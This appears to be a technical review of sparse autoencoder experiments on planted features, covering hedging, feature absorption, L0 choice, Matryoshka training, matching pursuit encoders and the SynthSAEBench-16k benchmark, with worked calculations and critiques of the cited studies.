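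One way to test how hedging changes with width in a language model is to add 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continue training. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder vector should lose the components that the new latents now represent. The test measures how far the old decoder vectors move within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracts the movement expected for 64 random directions. It uses only decoder vectors because absorption doesn't change the parent's decoder vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the movement was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below than at higher widths, but it was still above the random level at 65,536, the largest width tested.

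Ordinary correlation may matter less when other difficulties are present. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of random correlations from 0 to 0.25, which had smaller effects than varying superposition. They suspect superposition and hierarchy overshadow correlation in that model.

### Five latents for twenty features

An autoencoder with one latent and two features has few options for what to represent. chanind and Till tested a larger case, planting 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and training autoencoders with five latents. From the first feature to the last, strength fell from 20 to 1 while the probability of appearing rose to 0.3. Leaving out a feature adds its probability times its squared strength to the average reconstruction error, and this increase is largest for features 4 to 8. When the features were independent, tied and untied autoencoders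 both learned exactly those five.

The experimenters then made feature 12, which is too weak to get its own latent, the parent of features 5 and 7. The tied autoencoder, which had handled nested features perfectly when it had enough latents, now mixed part of feature 12 into the latents for both children. Each of these latents also acquired a negative component of the other child, probably so that feature 12 would not be counted twice when both children were present.

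The negative components also keep the two latents perpendicular. Suppose each latent has a component of 1 along its own feature and $c$ along feature 12. Without the negative components, their overlap (dot product) would be $c^2$. Giving each latent a component of $-c^2/2$ along the other child's feature reduces the overlap to zero, so a loss term that penalises overlapping latents would not help.

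The mixture is visible in the distribution of activations. A clean latent's activations had one peak, but each mixed latent's had four. A mixed latent fired strongly on its own child and weakly when feature 12 appeared without that child, and each of these levels split in two depending on whether the other child was present.

chanind and Till based a correction on this pattern, on the assumption that the highest peak belongs to the feature the latent should represent. They estimated each latent's maximum activation over the last 50 batches and set a threshold $\tau_j$ at 0.7 times that value. They then added a loss term that pushes the latent to be perpendicular to inputs below the threshold:

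$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{aux}}}{BK}\sum_{i,j}\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } z_{ij} > \tau_j\\ \cos^2(a_i - b,\, w_j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $i$, $b$ is the bias, $B$ is the batch size and $K$ is the number of latents. They set $\lambda_{\text{aux}} = 10{,}000$ and trained on 150 million samples, leaving the term out for the first 50 million and phasing it in over the next 50 million. The autoencoder again recovered features 4 to 8 exactly.

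The correction did less well when the parent was feature 6, the feature whose omission raised the loss most. Without the correction, the autoencoder used two latents for mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7 and the spare one for feature 3. With it, all five latents were clean, but they represented features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, so the parent was missing. The same thing happened when the experimenters squeezed the features into 19 dimensions.

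This method is poorly suited to parents. In the worked example, the mixed latent fires at 0.97 on the parent alone and at 1.20 when the child is also present. The threshold would be 0.84, below both, so the extra term would never penalise the mixture. chanind and Till recognise that a parent's latent would need the reverse treatment, with the high peaks projected out. They struggled to make the correction work on a language model, and suspect that the model's activation peaks overlap too much to separate.

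### Enough latents, but too few active

An autoencoder can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature.

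They then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to make sure any error came from the loss and not from an unlucky start. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature, but no components of one another. The component became negative when the experimenters reversed the correlation and disappeared when they removed it. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

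Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct solution is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. They consider a tied TopK autoencoder without biases and add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to the latent for feature $i$. On inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but its latent is not among the top $k$, the error falls at a rate of $2 m_i m_j$ per unit of $\varepsilon$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. On all other inputs, the error changes only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss.

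The proof does not fully explain the experiment. Strengths are positive, so the proof predicts positive mixing for any two features that ever compete for a place, including independent and negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the negative components to a change of sign in the product $m_i m_j$, but that product cannot be negative. The decoder bias, which the proof omits, is a more likely explanation. If the bias supplies the average missing amount of feature $j$, the sign of the mixing depends on whether more or less than this average is missing when latent $i$ fires, and that depends on the sign of the correlation.

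Their smallest numerical example also shows how close this effect is to absorption. One feature is present alone on 40% of inputs and with a second feature on another 40%, and only one of two latents may fire on each input. The correct latents have an average error of 0.4. If the first latent becomes a mixture of the two features with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the error falls to 0.154. But the second feature never appears without the first, so the two are nested as child and parent, and absorption reduces the error to zero with latents along $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$. Tying the weights does not prevent absorption here, because the parent's latent turns off as a result of the limit of one active latent.

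A larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features present. (The stated probabilities, which fall linearly from 0.345 to 0.05, would give an average of 9.9. A starting value of about 0.39 would fit the other figures better.) At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned every feature exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features together. At 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.

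The autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An autoencoder built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at low L0 the correct dictionary would look worse than a wrong one on such a plot.

An autoencoder that started training with too low an L0 kept many incorrect latents even after its L0 rose from 2 to 11, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 ended with the correct features. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

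The correct L0 depends on width. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the cleanest latents appeared near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features present at once. Even there, some hedging remained because the autoencoder was too narrow.

Nobody knows the true L0 outside planted data, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors. Latents that share a mixed-in feature point in more similar directions, and in the 50-feature model the average was lowest at an L0 of 11. In language models, the average can be flat over a wide range of L0, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best value. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it suggests an L0 of about 200 to 250, while most published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

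Setting L0 too high is similar to making the autoencoder too wide. In the discussion under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the forum version of this work, one of the researchers remarks that in both cases the autoencoder has more capacity than the data require and misuses it.

All these explanations compare the losses of different solutions, but training may not reach the best one. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying the share of features in nested pairs. None recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that met the criterion for merging two features. Nesting made almost no difference. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best-matching latent for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7.

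The codes were also far too dense. With half of the pairs nested, about six features were present on an average input, yet between 75 and 122 of the 256 latents fired, counting even tiny activations. Almost any 64 directions span a 64-dimensional space, so a code this dense can reconstruct its inputs without recovering the features. Doubling the training time did not help, but doubling the width to 512 raised the share of recovered features from 0.1% to 3.6%, a larger gain than Plascencia obtained by changing the penalty or the amount of nesting.

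## A tree of features and autoencoders trained in nested sizes

Wide autoencoders are prone to absorption and narrow ones to hedging. Matryoshka training is meant to avoid both problems by training several widths at once inside one autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues first tested it on planted features arranged in a tree.

### The tree

The tree has 20 features in 20 dimensions, each with its own direction and each either on or off. To generate an input, the experimenters start at a root that is always on and work outwards. A feature can turn on only if its parent is on, and it does so with a probability specific to that branch. Some siblings are mutually exclusive, as a single punctuation mark can't be both a comma and a full stop. The input is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. The root is not one of the 20 features, and anything it adds to the sum is the same on every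 input, so the decoder bias can supply it.

An average of 1.23 features are active per input. Bussmann and colleagues trained two ReLU autoencoders with 20 latents each, one with the standard loss and one with the Matryoshka loss, for 40,000 steps of 200 inputs. Their appendix describes how they adjusted each autoencoder's sparsity penalty during training to bring its L0 to the true average. Both autoencoders had the correct width and target L0, but as in the four-feature test, this does not rule out absorption.

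### The nested loss

Put the latents in a fixed order and call the first $m$ of them a prefix. The reconstruction from a prefix uses only those latents:

$$\hat a_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j w_j$$

The Matryoshka loss adds up the ordinary loss over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths, which always includes the full width:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big( \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \Big)$$

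If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full width, this is the standard loss.

The encoder computes each activation once, so a latent has the same activation in every prefix that contains it. An early latent therefore has to help reconstruct the input both with and without the later latents.

The experimenter can fix the prefix lengths in advance or draw them at random. In the tree test, each batch used the full length of 20 and nine others drawn at random, with shorter lengths more likely. For language models, Bussmann and colleagues used five fixed lengths, which scored slightly better than random ones and increased training time by about half.

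The spacing of the sizes matters because the loss discourages absorption between two latents only if some prefix ends between them. The five fixed sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, so more than half of the latents come after the fourth size. If a parent and its child both have their latents there, the loss does not discourage absorption between them.

### One parent and two children

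A small example shows how a short prefix penalises holes. Suppose a parent feature and its two children have perpendicular directions $e_0$, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each with strength 1. The parent appears alone on 20% of inputs, with the first child on 5%, and with the second child on another 5%. The children never appear together. The autoencoder has three latents, and the parent's comes first. The loss uses two prefixes, one containing only the parent's latent and the other containing all three.

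Suppose absorption is complete. All three latents together still reconstruct every input exactly, as the correct latents do. The parent's latent alone gives these squared errors:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Correct latent | Latent with holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and first child | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Parent and second child | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.10 | 0.20 |

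When a child is present, the correct latent outputs $e_0$ and misses only the child, while the latent with holes outputs nothing and misses both features.

The holes still reduce the sparsity penalty. With decoder vectors of length 1, the average activation summed over both prefixes is 0.54 with holes and 0.70 without. The correct solution therefore has the lower loss when $0.10 > 0.16\lambda$, which means $\lambda$ below about 0.63. Under the standard loss, the solution with holes has the lower loss for every positive $\lambda$.

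Very shallow holes are still worthwhile, as they were when the child sometimes appeared without its parent. The best depth (the activation that the parent's latent loses when a child is present) is about $\lambda$, which was $3\times10^{-5}$ in the main four-feature test.

A prefix of length two, containing the latents for the parent and the first child, would add a second penalty on the hole for the second child, but none on the hole for the first child, because it includes that child's latent. So when prefix lengths are drawn at random, a child's latent is less able to absorb the parent the later it comes in the order.

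### What the two autoencoders learned

As the four-feature test would predict, the standard autoencoder's parent latents stopped firing when one of their children fired, and the decoder vectors for parents and children were very similar. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the parent latents kept firing whichever child was present. The matrix of cosines between its decoder vectors and the planted directions was close to diagonal, with small nonzero entries off the diagonal. Bussmann and colleagues present this comparison as heat maps and give no recovery score.

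An earlier version of the test, in 30 dimensions and with strengths that varied by about 5%, gave the same result on most runs. On the others, usually one latent, but sometimes a few, got stuck in a wrong solution.

### The mixing that remains

The small off-diagonal entries show that a parent's decoder vector contains a little of each child. A child's decoder vector contains small negative amounts of its siblings and even smaller negative amounts of its parent.

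The short prefixes can explain all of this. A prefix that includes the parent's latent but not the children's is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so it hedges. When a longer prefix includes a child's latent, that latent has to correct for whatever the parent's latent wrongly adds.

The example with two children shows how large these effects should be. If the sparsity penalty is negligible, the following decoder vectors minimise the total error of the two prefixes:

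| | Parent's direction | First child's direction | Second child's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| First child's latent | −0.09 | 0.99 | −0.13 |
| Second child's latent | −0.09 | −0.13 | 0.99 |

When an input contains the parent and the first child but not the second, the parent's latent adds 0.12 of the second child, and the first child's latent subtracts it. The parent's latent also fires at 1.10, compared with 0.99 when the parent is alone, because its encoder vector contains some of the first child. As a result, it overshoots the parent's direction by 0.08, which the first child's latent also subtracts. The total error is 0.089, compared with 0.100 for the planted directions, so the planted directions are not optimal under the Matryoshka loss either.

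If this explanation is right, using more prefixes should not help, because every length that separates a parent from a child adds to the pressure to hedge. Training on the tree with all possible prefix lengths in every batch still left the same small mixing in the better of two runs. In the other run, one feature had no latent.

The parent latent should match $e_0$, because the generator adds $e_0$ as a separate term and the method is meant to recover such terms. One can still argue that a slightly mixed parent latent is reasonable, because it points closer to the centre of the inputs it represents than $e_0$ does. In the example, the average of all inputs containing the parent is $e_0 + \tfrac16 e_1 + \tfrac16 e_2$.

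### Weighting the sizes

Since hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder vector in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving each prefix its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \Big( \lVert a - \hat a_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j \Big)$$

Weights of 1 give the ordinary Matryoshka loss. Setting every weight except the last to 0 gives the standard loss.

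They tested this on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children accompanied it 15% of the time. The autoencoder had four latents and one inner prefix, which contained only the parent's latent and had weight $\beta$. Training started from the correct solution, so the test shows how the loss moves the latents from there, but not whether training from scratch would reach that solution.

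With $\beta = 0$, the encoder vector of the parent's latent had negative components along all three children's features. The components were positive at infinite $\beta$, where only the inner prefix determined the parent's latent. At $\beta = 0.25$ they nearly vanished, and the autoencoder was almost perfect.

However, no single weight suits every child. When the children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best value found was 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. One would expect this pattern because mixing a child into a short prefix helps the prefix more the more often the child accompanies its parent, whereas absorption reduces activation by about the same amount each time the child appears. The best $\beta$ should also depend on $\lambda$, since a stronger sparsity penalty encourages absorption but not hedging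 of a nested child.

Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate coefficient for each latent. They found the values of 0.25 and 0.17 by comparing the latents with the planted features, which nobody can do in a language model. For Gemma 2 2B they instead fixed the ratio between the weights of successive sizes, and a ratio of about 0.75 improved several benchmark scores over both the standard loss and the ordinary Matryoshka loss. Bussmann and colleagues tried weighting each size by the number of latents it added, which favors the largest sizes. This improved reconstruction but made absorption worse.

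### Where the tree suits the method

Matryoshka training relies on the early latents learning the parent features. The tree makes this easy because all features are about equally strong and a parent is always at least as common as its child. Suppose instead that a parent of strength 1 is present on 20% of inputs and its child is present on 5% but three times as strong. The best single direction for these inputs is about 0.42 times the parent direction plus 0.91 times the child direction. This is close to the direction of a child's latent that has absorbed its parent, so training with a short prefix would encourage the mixture it is meant to prevent.

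The tree also gives each feature exactly one parent. Bussmann and colleagues traced related latents across autoencoders of different sizes in a small language model and found that some latents had several plausible parents. To draw a tree, they kept only the closest parent for each latent.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted the tree so that features on the same level had overlapping directions while features on different levels stayed perpendicular, because earlier work had found a similar arrangement in language models. They measured how well each autoencoder reproduced the similarities within a level and whether it introduced false similarities between levels. The Matryoshka autoencoder suppressed the similarities within a level.

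Residual mixing may be part of the reason. In the example with two children, the siblings' planted directions are perpendicular, but their latents' decoder vectors have a cosine of about −0.25 because each contains a negative amount of the other. The same effect would make similar siblings look less similar than they are.

Costa and colleagues propose a different encoder, based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm. It picks the latent that best matches the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. After each step the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just used, which suits parents and children with perpendicular directions but does not force siblings to be perpendicular to each other. In their test, only this design preserved the structure both within and between levels. They built the test around the property the encoder favors, so the test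 has the same limitation as the original tree.

In the tree, whether one feature is the parent of another depends only on when the two fire. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tree SAE* that this is not enough. In autoencoders trained on a language model, they found a latent that fired on 20% of tokens without any clear meaning, yet by firing alone it counted as a parent of most of the interpretable latents. Another latent, for time words such as "today" and "morning", counted as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat" because the time latent fired weakly on those words.

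They therefore add a second condition, which compares both decoder vectors with the child's true direction $d_c^*$:

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot w_{\text{child}},\; d_c^* \cdot w_{\text{parent}}\big)$$

A high score requires both latents to help reconstruct the child. Cao and colleagues estimate $d_c^*$ with a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the inputs on which the child's latent fires from the rest. This condition filtered out the false pairs above, but it could reject correct pairs when the planted features have perpendicular directions. A probe for a planted child needs only the child's own direction, which is perpendicular to the parent's, so a perfectly recovered pair could score zero. The score would rise if the parent's latent hedged. The tree and this condition therefore define hierarchy differently, and an autoencoder that does well on one need not do well on the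 other.

The advantage of Matryoshka training also disappears in a test with known features but no planted tree. Bussmann and colleagues trained several designs on a network that plays chess, where the features to look for can be read from the board position. Matryoshka autoencoders did about as well as the others at an L0 of up to 150 and slightly worse above that. As a possible explanation, they suggest that such a high L0 is a large share of the network's 512 dimensions. Features such as which piece stands on which square may also have little nesting, which would leave few holes for the method to repair.

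## Sixteen thousand planted features with a hierarchy

Most earlier tests with nested features planted 20 features or fewer, usually in perpendicular directions. A language model presumably has far more features, with overlapping directions and several levels of nesting. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench-16k, a standard generator with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. It combines hierarchy, correlation, superposition and very uneven firing rates.

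### How the generator makes one activation

The generator sets the feature directions once, starting with random vectors and adjusting them for 100 steps to reduce their overlap. A typical feature still has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

The features include 128 trees, each with three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. The trees contain 10,880 features, about two-thirds of the total, and the other 5,504 features are outside them. The target firing rates follow Zipf's law, so a feature's rate falls as a power of its rank. The rates range from 40% of inputs for the most frequent feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and parents always rank above their children.

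For each activation, the generator then takes these steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from a bell curve, with slight correlations between features. A feature fires provisionally if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on its rate.
2. It works down each tree from the root and switches off any feature whose parent is off.
3. If several children of one parent are still on, it keeps one at random.
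4. It draws a strength for each remaining feature, with a mean between 5.0 for frequent features and 4.0 for rare ones.
5. It multiplies each child's strength by its parent's strength on this input, divided by the parent's average strength. A child drawn at 4.5 ends up at 5.4 if its parent fires at 6 and averages 5.
6. It adds up the directions weighted by their strengths, plus a constant offset.

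An average of 34 features are active at the end.

Steps 2 and 3 would make children too rare, so the generator raises their provisional rates in step 1. For a child with target rate $p_i$, a parent with rate $p_P$ and siblings $j$, the provisional rate is

$$\tilde p_i = \min\Big(1,\; \frac{p_i}{p_P}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}\Big)\Big)$$

Below the most frequent roots, the target rates of four siblings add up to more than their parent's rate, which is impossible if only one can fire at a time. As a side effect, the correction formula then makes the provisional rates so high that a parent almost always has exactly one active child. But in the four-feature test, the parent was alone on 80% of its occurrences.

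Step 5 also makes absorption easier, because the child's strength rises and falls with the parent's, which keeps the ratio between them steadier. In the four-feature test, absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied independently.

### What the autoencoders recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models are probably too narrow as well. The 4,096 most frequent features are the top three levels of every tree and about a sixth of the bottom level. About 25 of the 34 features active on an average input belong to this group. If an autoencoder learns this group, 992 parents have children with latents, which allows absorption, and another 1,696 have children without latents, which encourages hedging.

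Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with five random seeds each. These are the averages for three of them:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean cosine, one-to-one matching | F1 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 25 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Matryoshka | 25 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Matching pursuit | 20 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
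| Matching pursuit | 25 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |

Random latents would have a mean cosine of about 0.15, so all three designs learned a good deal.

As L0 increased from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell. The correct L0 for the 4,096 most frequent features is about 25, yet BatchTopK detected features better at 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An autoencoder that absorbs parents needs fewer active latents, so at an L0 of 25 it has more than it needs, and the extra latents probably fire when their features are absent. Mean cosine is much less sensitive to excess L0. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the same data and found that mean cosine stayed high at high L0, while F1 peaked and then fell in most designs.

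No design exceeded an F1 of about 0.88, but linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the same activations. Overlap between features therefore doesn't explain the shortfall.

The highest realistic mean cosine, however, is below 1. In the discussion under a March 2026 post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes training only a decoder, with 4,096 latents set to the true strengths of their features. With this perfect encoder, the mean cosine was about 0.87. Hedging is a likely reason. If a parent always appears with one of four equally common children, and none of the children has a latent, the parent's decoder vector has the lowest error when it includes a quarter of each child. Its cosine with the parent is then $1/\sqrt{1 + 4/16} \approx 0.89$.

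### Switching correlation and hierarchy on and off

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation setting from 0 to 0.25, F1 fell slightly and mean cosine showed no clear trend. Changing the number of underlying factors that produce the correlations, from 1 to 100, made almost no difference.

These correlations are weak, though. At the default setting of 0.1, the random numbers for a typical pair of features have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Suppose one feature fires on 10% of inputs and another on 1%. If they are independent, the common feature fires on 10% of the inputs where the rare one fires. A typical positive correlation raises this to about 12.5%, whereas nesting the rare feature under the common one raises it to 100%.

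The experiment also tests a narrower range of correlations than its settings suggest. The generator shrinks all the correlations whenever the shared factors would account for more than 99% of any feature's random number. With 16,384 features and the default of 25 factors, this should happen at a setting of about 0.125, so every higher setting gives roughly the same correlations. The experiment therefore shows that weak correlations do little harm in this model. By comparison, in the earlier two-feature test of hedging, the presence of one feature doubled the other's rate.

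Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried a deeper hierarchy, with two children per parent and up to six levels below the root, and found the same general pattern. They report no run without the hierarchy. Measuring how much of the shortfall comes from nesting would require such a run, with everything else kept fixed.

Matryoshka training raised F1 from 0.73 to 0.88 at an L0 of 25 while explaining slightly less variance. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, where features were independent, Matryoshka autoencoders had no such advantage over BatchTopK. This difference is some indirect evidence that the advantage comes from hierarchy, although the two data sets differ in many other ways.

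The benchmark also suits Matryoshka training unusually well. The four prefixes contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The first matches the number of roots, and the next two are close to the number of features in the top two levels (640) and top three levels (2,688). Boundaries this close to the levels of the tree should help prevent absorption, but nobody knows where such boundaries would lie in a language model.

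### Better reconstruction without the planted features

Of the five designs, the matching pursuit autoencoder explained the most variance but had the lowest F1. Its 4,096 latents had only about 3,400 different best-matching features, so many latents were duplicates.

An autoencoder that perfectly reproduced only the 4,096 most frequent features would explain roughly three-quarters of the variance, because about 25 of the 34 active features are in that group. Hedging can add a few percentage points by approximating the average contribution of missing children. Matching pursuit reached 84%, which suggests it had another source of improvement.

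That source is probably chance overlap. When the encoder picks a latent with decoder vector $w$, it subtracts $(w \cdot r)\,w$ from the remainder $r$, which reduces the remainder's squared length by $(w \cdot r)^2$ whether or not the latent's feature is present. After the first steps remove the clearest features, much of what remains comes from features that have no latent. Some latent will overlap slightly with this remainder by chance, and picking it lowers the error.

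A calculation with 4,096 random decoder vectors shows how the benefit depends on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Cosine of the best chance match | Share of squared remainder removed per step | Removed after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.23 | 5.1% | 40% |
| 768 | 0.13 | 1.7% | 16% |
| 1,536 | 0.09 | 0.8% | 8% |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this range with the same 16,384 features and an L0 of 25. As they reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap, matching pursuit explained more variance, but its mean cosine and F1 fell. Every other design explained less variance. An ordinary encoder computes all its activations at once from the input, so its latents can't be fitted to what the others leave unexplained.

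The design failed here even though *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced it partly to capture hierarchical features. Costa, Fel and colleagues had also argued in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, from tests on handwritten digits, that ordinary encoders rely on features being nearly perpendicular. But the hierarchy in SynthSAEBench-16k affects only when features fire and how strongly. Parent, child and sibling directions are all nearly perpendicular, so the benchmark lacks the overlapping siblings on which matching pursuit had done well.

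The benchmark version also takes the full number of steps on every input, even when the input contains few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicates training and had not improved earlier results. A good stopping rule might avoid some of the chance matches.

A different encoder showed the same pattern. The autoencoder in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* computes its activations, then uses the remaining error to correct them. One correction improved recovery of the planted features. More than three increased the variance explained but worsened recovery. Some flexibility can therefore help, as long as the encoder isn't flexible enough to fit the noise.

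### A second data set with much lower recovery

Recovery was far worse on the data that Korznikov and colleagues generated with uneven frequencies. Three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

Their generator has no hierarchy or correlation and gives each active feature a strength of around 1. In the simpler version, every feature fires on 0.625% of inputs. In the uneven version, the rates range from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

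In the uneven version, the most frequent 7–9% of features account for 50–60% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for more than 98%. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance without learning the rarer features. Learning only 7–9% of the features is a serious problem if the rare ones matter, as they do for many uses of interpretability.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies:

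| | SynthSAEBench-16k | Korznikov and colleagues, uneven version |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 21 | 32 |
| Signal relative to noise from overlap | About 5 | About 2 |
| Lowest target firing rate | 0.05% | 0.0003% |
| Latents per planted feature | 0.25 | 1 |
| Measure of recovery | Mean cosine of 4,096 matched pairs | Share of all features with a close match |

The second row compares a feature's strength with the typical interference from other active features, measured along that feature's direction. On this measure, Korznikov and colleagues set a much harder task. About half of their features also fire less often than the lowest target rate in SynthSAEBench-16k.

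BatchTopK recovered almost nothing even when all features were equally frequent, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. TopK recovered nearly all of those features, which shows that the overlap doesn't make recovery impossible. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of active latents on every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

They also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, scoring each by taking every planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and averaging over the features. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.64, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Matryoshka came last here but first in the other study on the same benchmark.

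The measure could account for some of this. Suppose an autoencoder has 4,096 latents whose matched features have a mean cosine of 0.79. The other 12,288 features have no latent, and their best chance match has a cosine of about 0.13. The average over all features is then $0.25 \times 0.79 + 0.75 \times 0.13 \approx 0.30$, so equally good autoencoders could score 0.79 when only matched features are averaged and 0.31 when all features are.

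But this can't explain everything. TopK scored 0.83 at an L0 of 100, which is hardly possible with 4,096 latents, because the features without their own latent would need an average cosine of at least 0.77. Korznikov and colleagues do not state the width, but it must have been larger than 4,096 for TopK, and presumably for the other designs too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, which recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' study.

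### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because, they argue, a sparse autoencoder design that fails on it has "little hope" of working on a real language model.

The argument also assumes that the planted data are at least as easy as real activations in every respect that matters to the design. Linear features make the data easier, but other choices could make them harder. The planted directions are random, whereas a trained network might arrange its features to reduce interference between those that often occur together. The link between the strengths of parents and children favors absorption, and real features may lack that link. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "best-case scenario", but Chanin wrote in a later post that they designed it to be difficult for sparse autoencoders, and the two descriptions are hard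 to reconcile.

Korznikov and colleagues similarly infer that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty". Realistic data could contain more dependencies between features but also less overlap, so the task could be harder or easier overall.

The argument also depends on what counts as failure. None of the five designs recovered the features perfectly, so a strict standard would rule them all out, and a perfect mean cosine is impossible at this width anyway. Judging the designs by degree makes more sense, but then the argument holds only if scores on planted data track performance on language models.

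The planted data reproduce two patterns seen in language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for autoencoders trained on language models, found that Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse on existing proxy measures but much better at separating features. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, matching pursuit reconstructs well but scores poorly on the same suite. Researchers already knew both patterns when the planted benchmark appeared, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a new design would be.

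A new design later gave a less encouraging result. Chanin's post describes experiments that Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, ran on the benchmark with light supervision. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and mean cosine from 0.78 to 0.84 by combining several changes to the Matryoshka autoencoder, including the single correction step in the encoder. On language models, that step seemed to break the autoencoder at the setting that had worked best on planted data, and at lower settings any benefit was hard to distinguish from noise. Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to this one set of planted features.

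This doesn't refute the lower-bound claim, which doesn't cover designs that pass. The rise in F1 supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that the architectures and their training were limiting recovery on the planted data. They also say that the bottleneck is not in the linear representation hypothesis, but that doesn't follow for language models, where the autoencoders could be flawed and the hypothesis also wrong.

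The inference is safer when one can trace a failure to its cause and check for that cause in a real network. Matching pursuit fails because of overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as the features in their benchmark. If the directions were random, the typical cosine between nearest neighbours would be about 0.13, close to the benchmark's 0.15. But how much a chance match helps depends on the number of dimensions and latents. With Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and an autoencoder of 65,536 latents, such a match would remove about 0.8% of the squared remainder per step, half as much as in the benchmark. The failure should therefore be milder in Gemma at the same L0, though autoencoders for language models often use a higher L0.

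## Points on a circle and on spheres

Every feature in SynthSAEBench-16k has a single direction, and only its strength varies. A feature that moves around a circle occupies a plane. An autoencoder can represent it with a few latents that act as coordinate axes for the plane and together describe every point, or with latents that tile the circle, each covering one stretch of it. Tiling can use far more latents, leaving fewer for other features.

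### Coordinates or tiles

The same choice arises inside neural networks. Researchers had found about ten neurons in a vision network that each responded to curves in a particular range of orientations, even though two numbers, a sine and a cosine, are enough to record a curve's orientation in an image. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah and Josh Batson built a toy model to find out why a network would use so many neurons.

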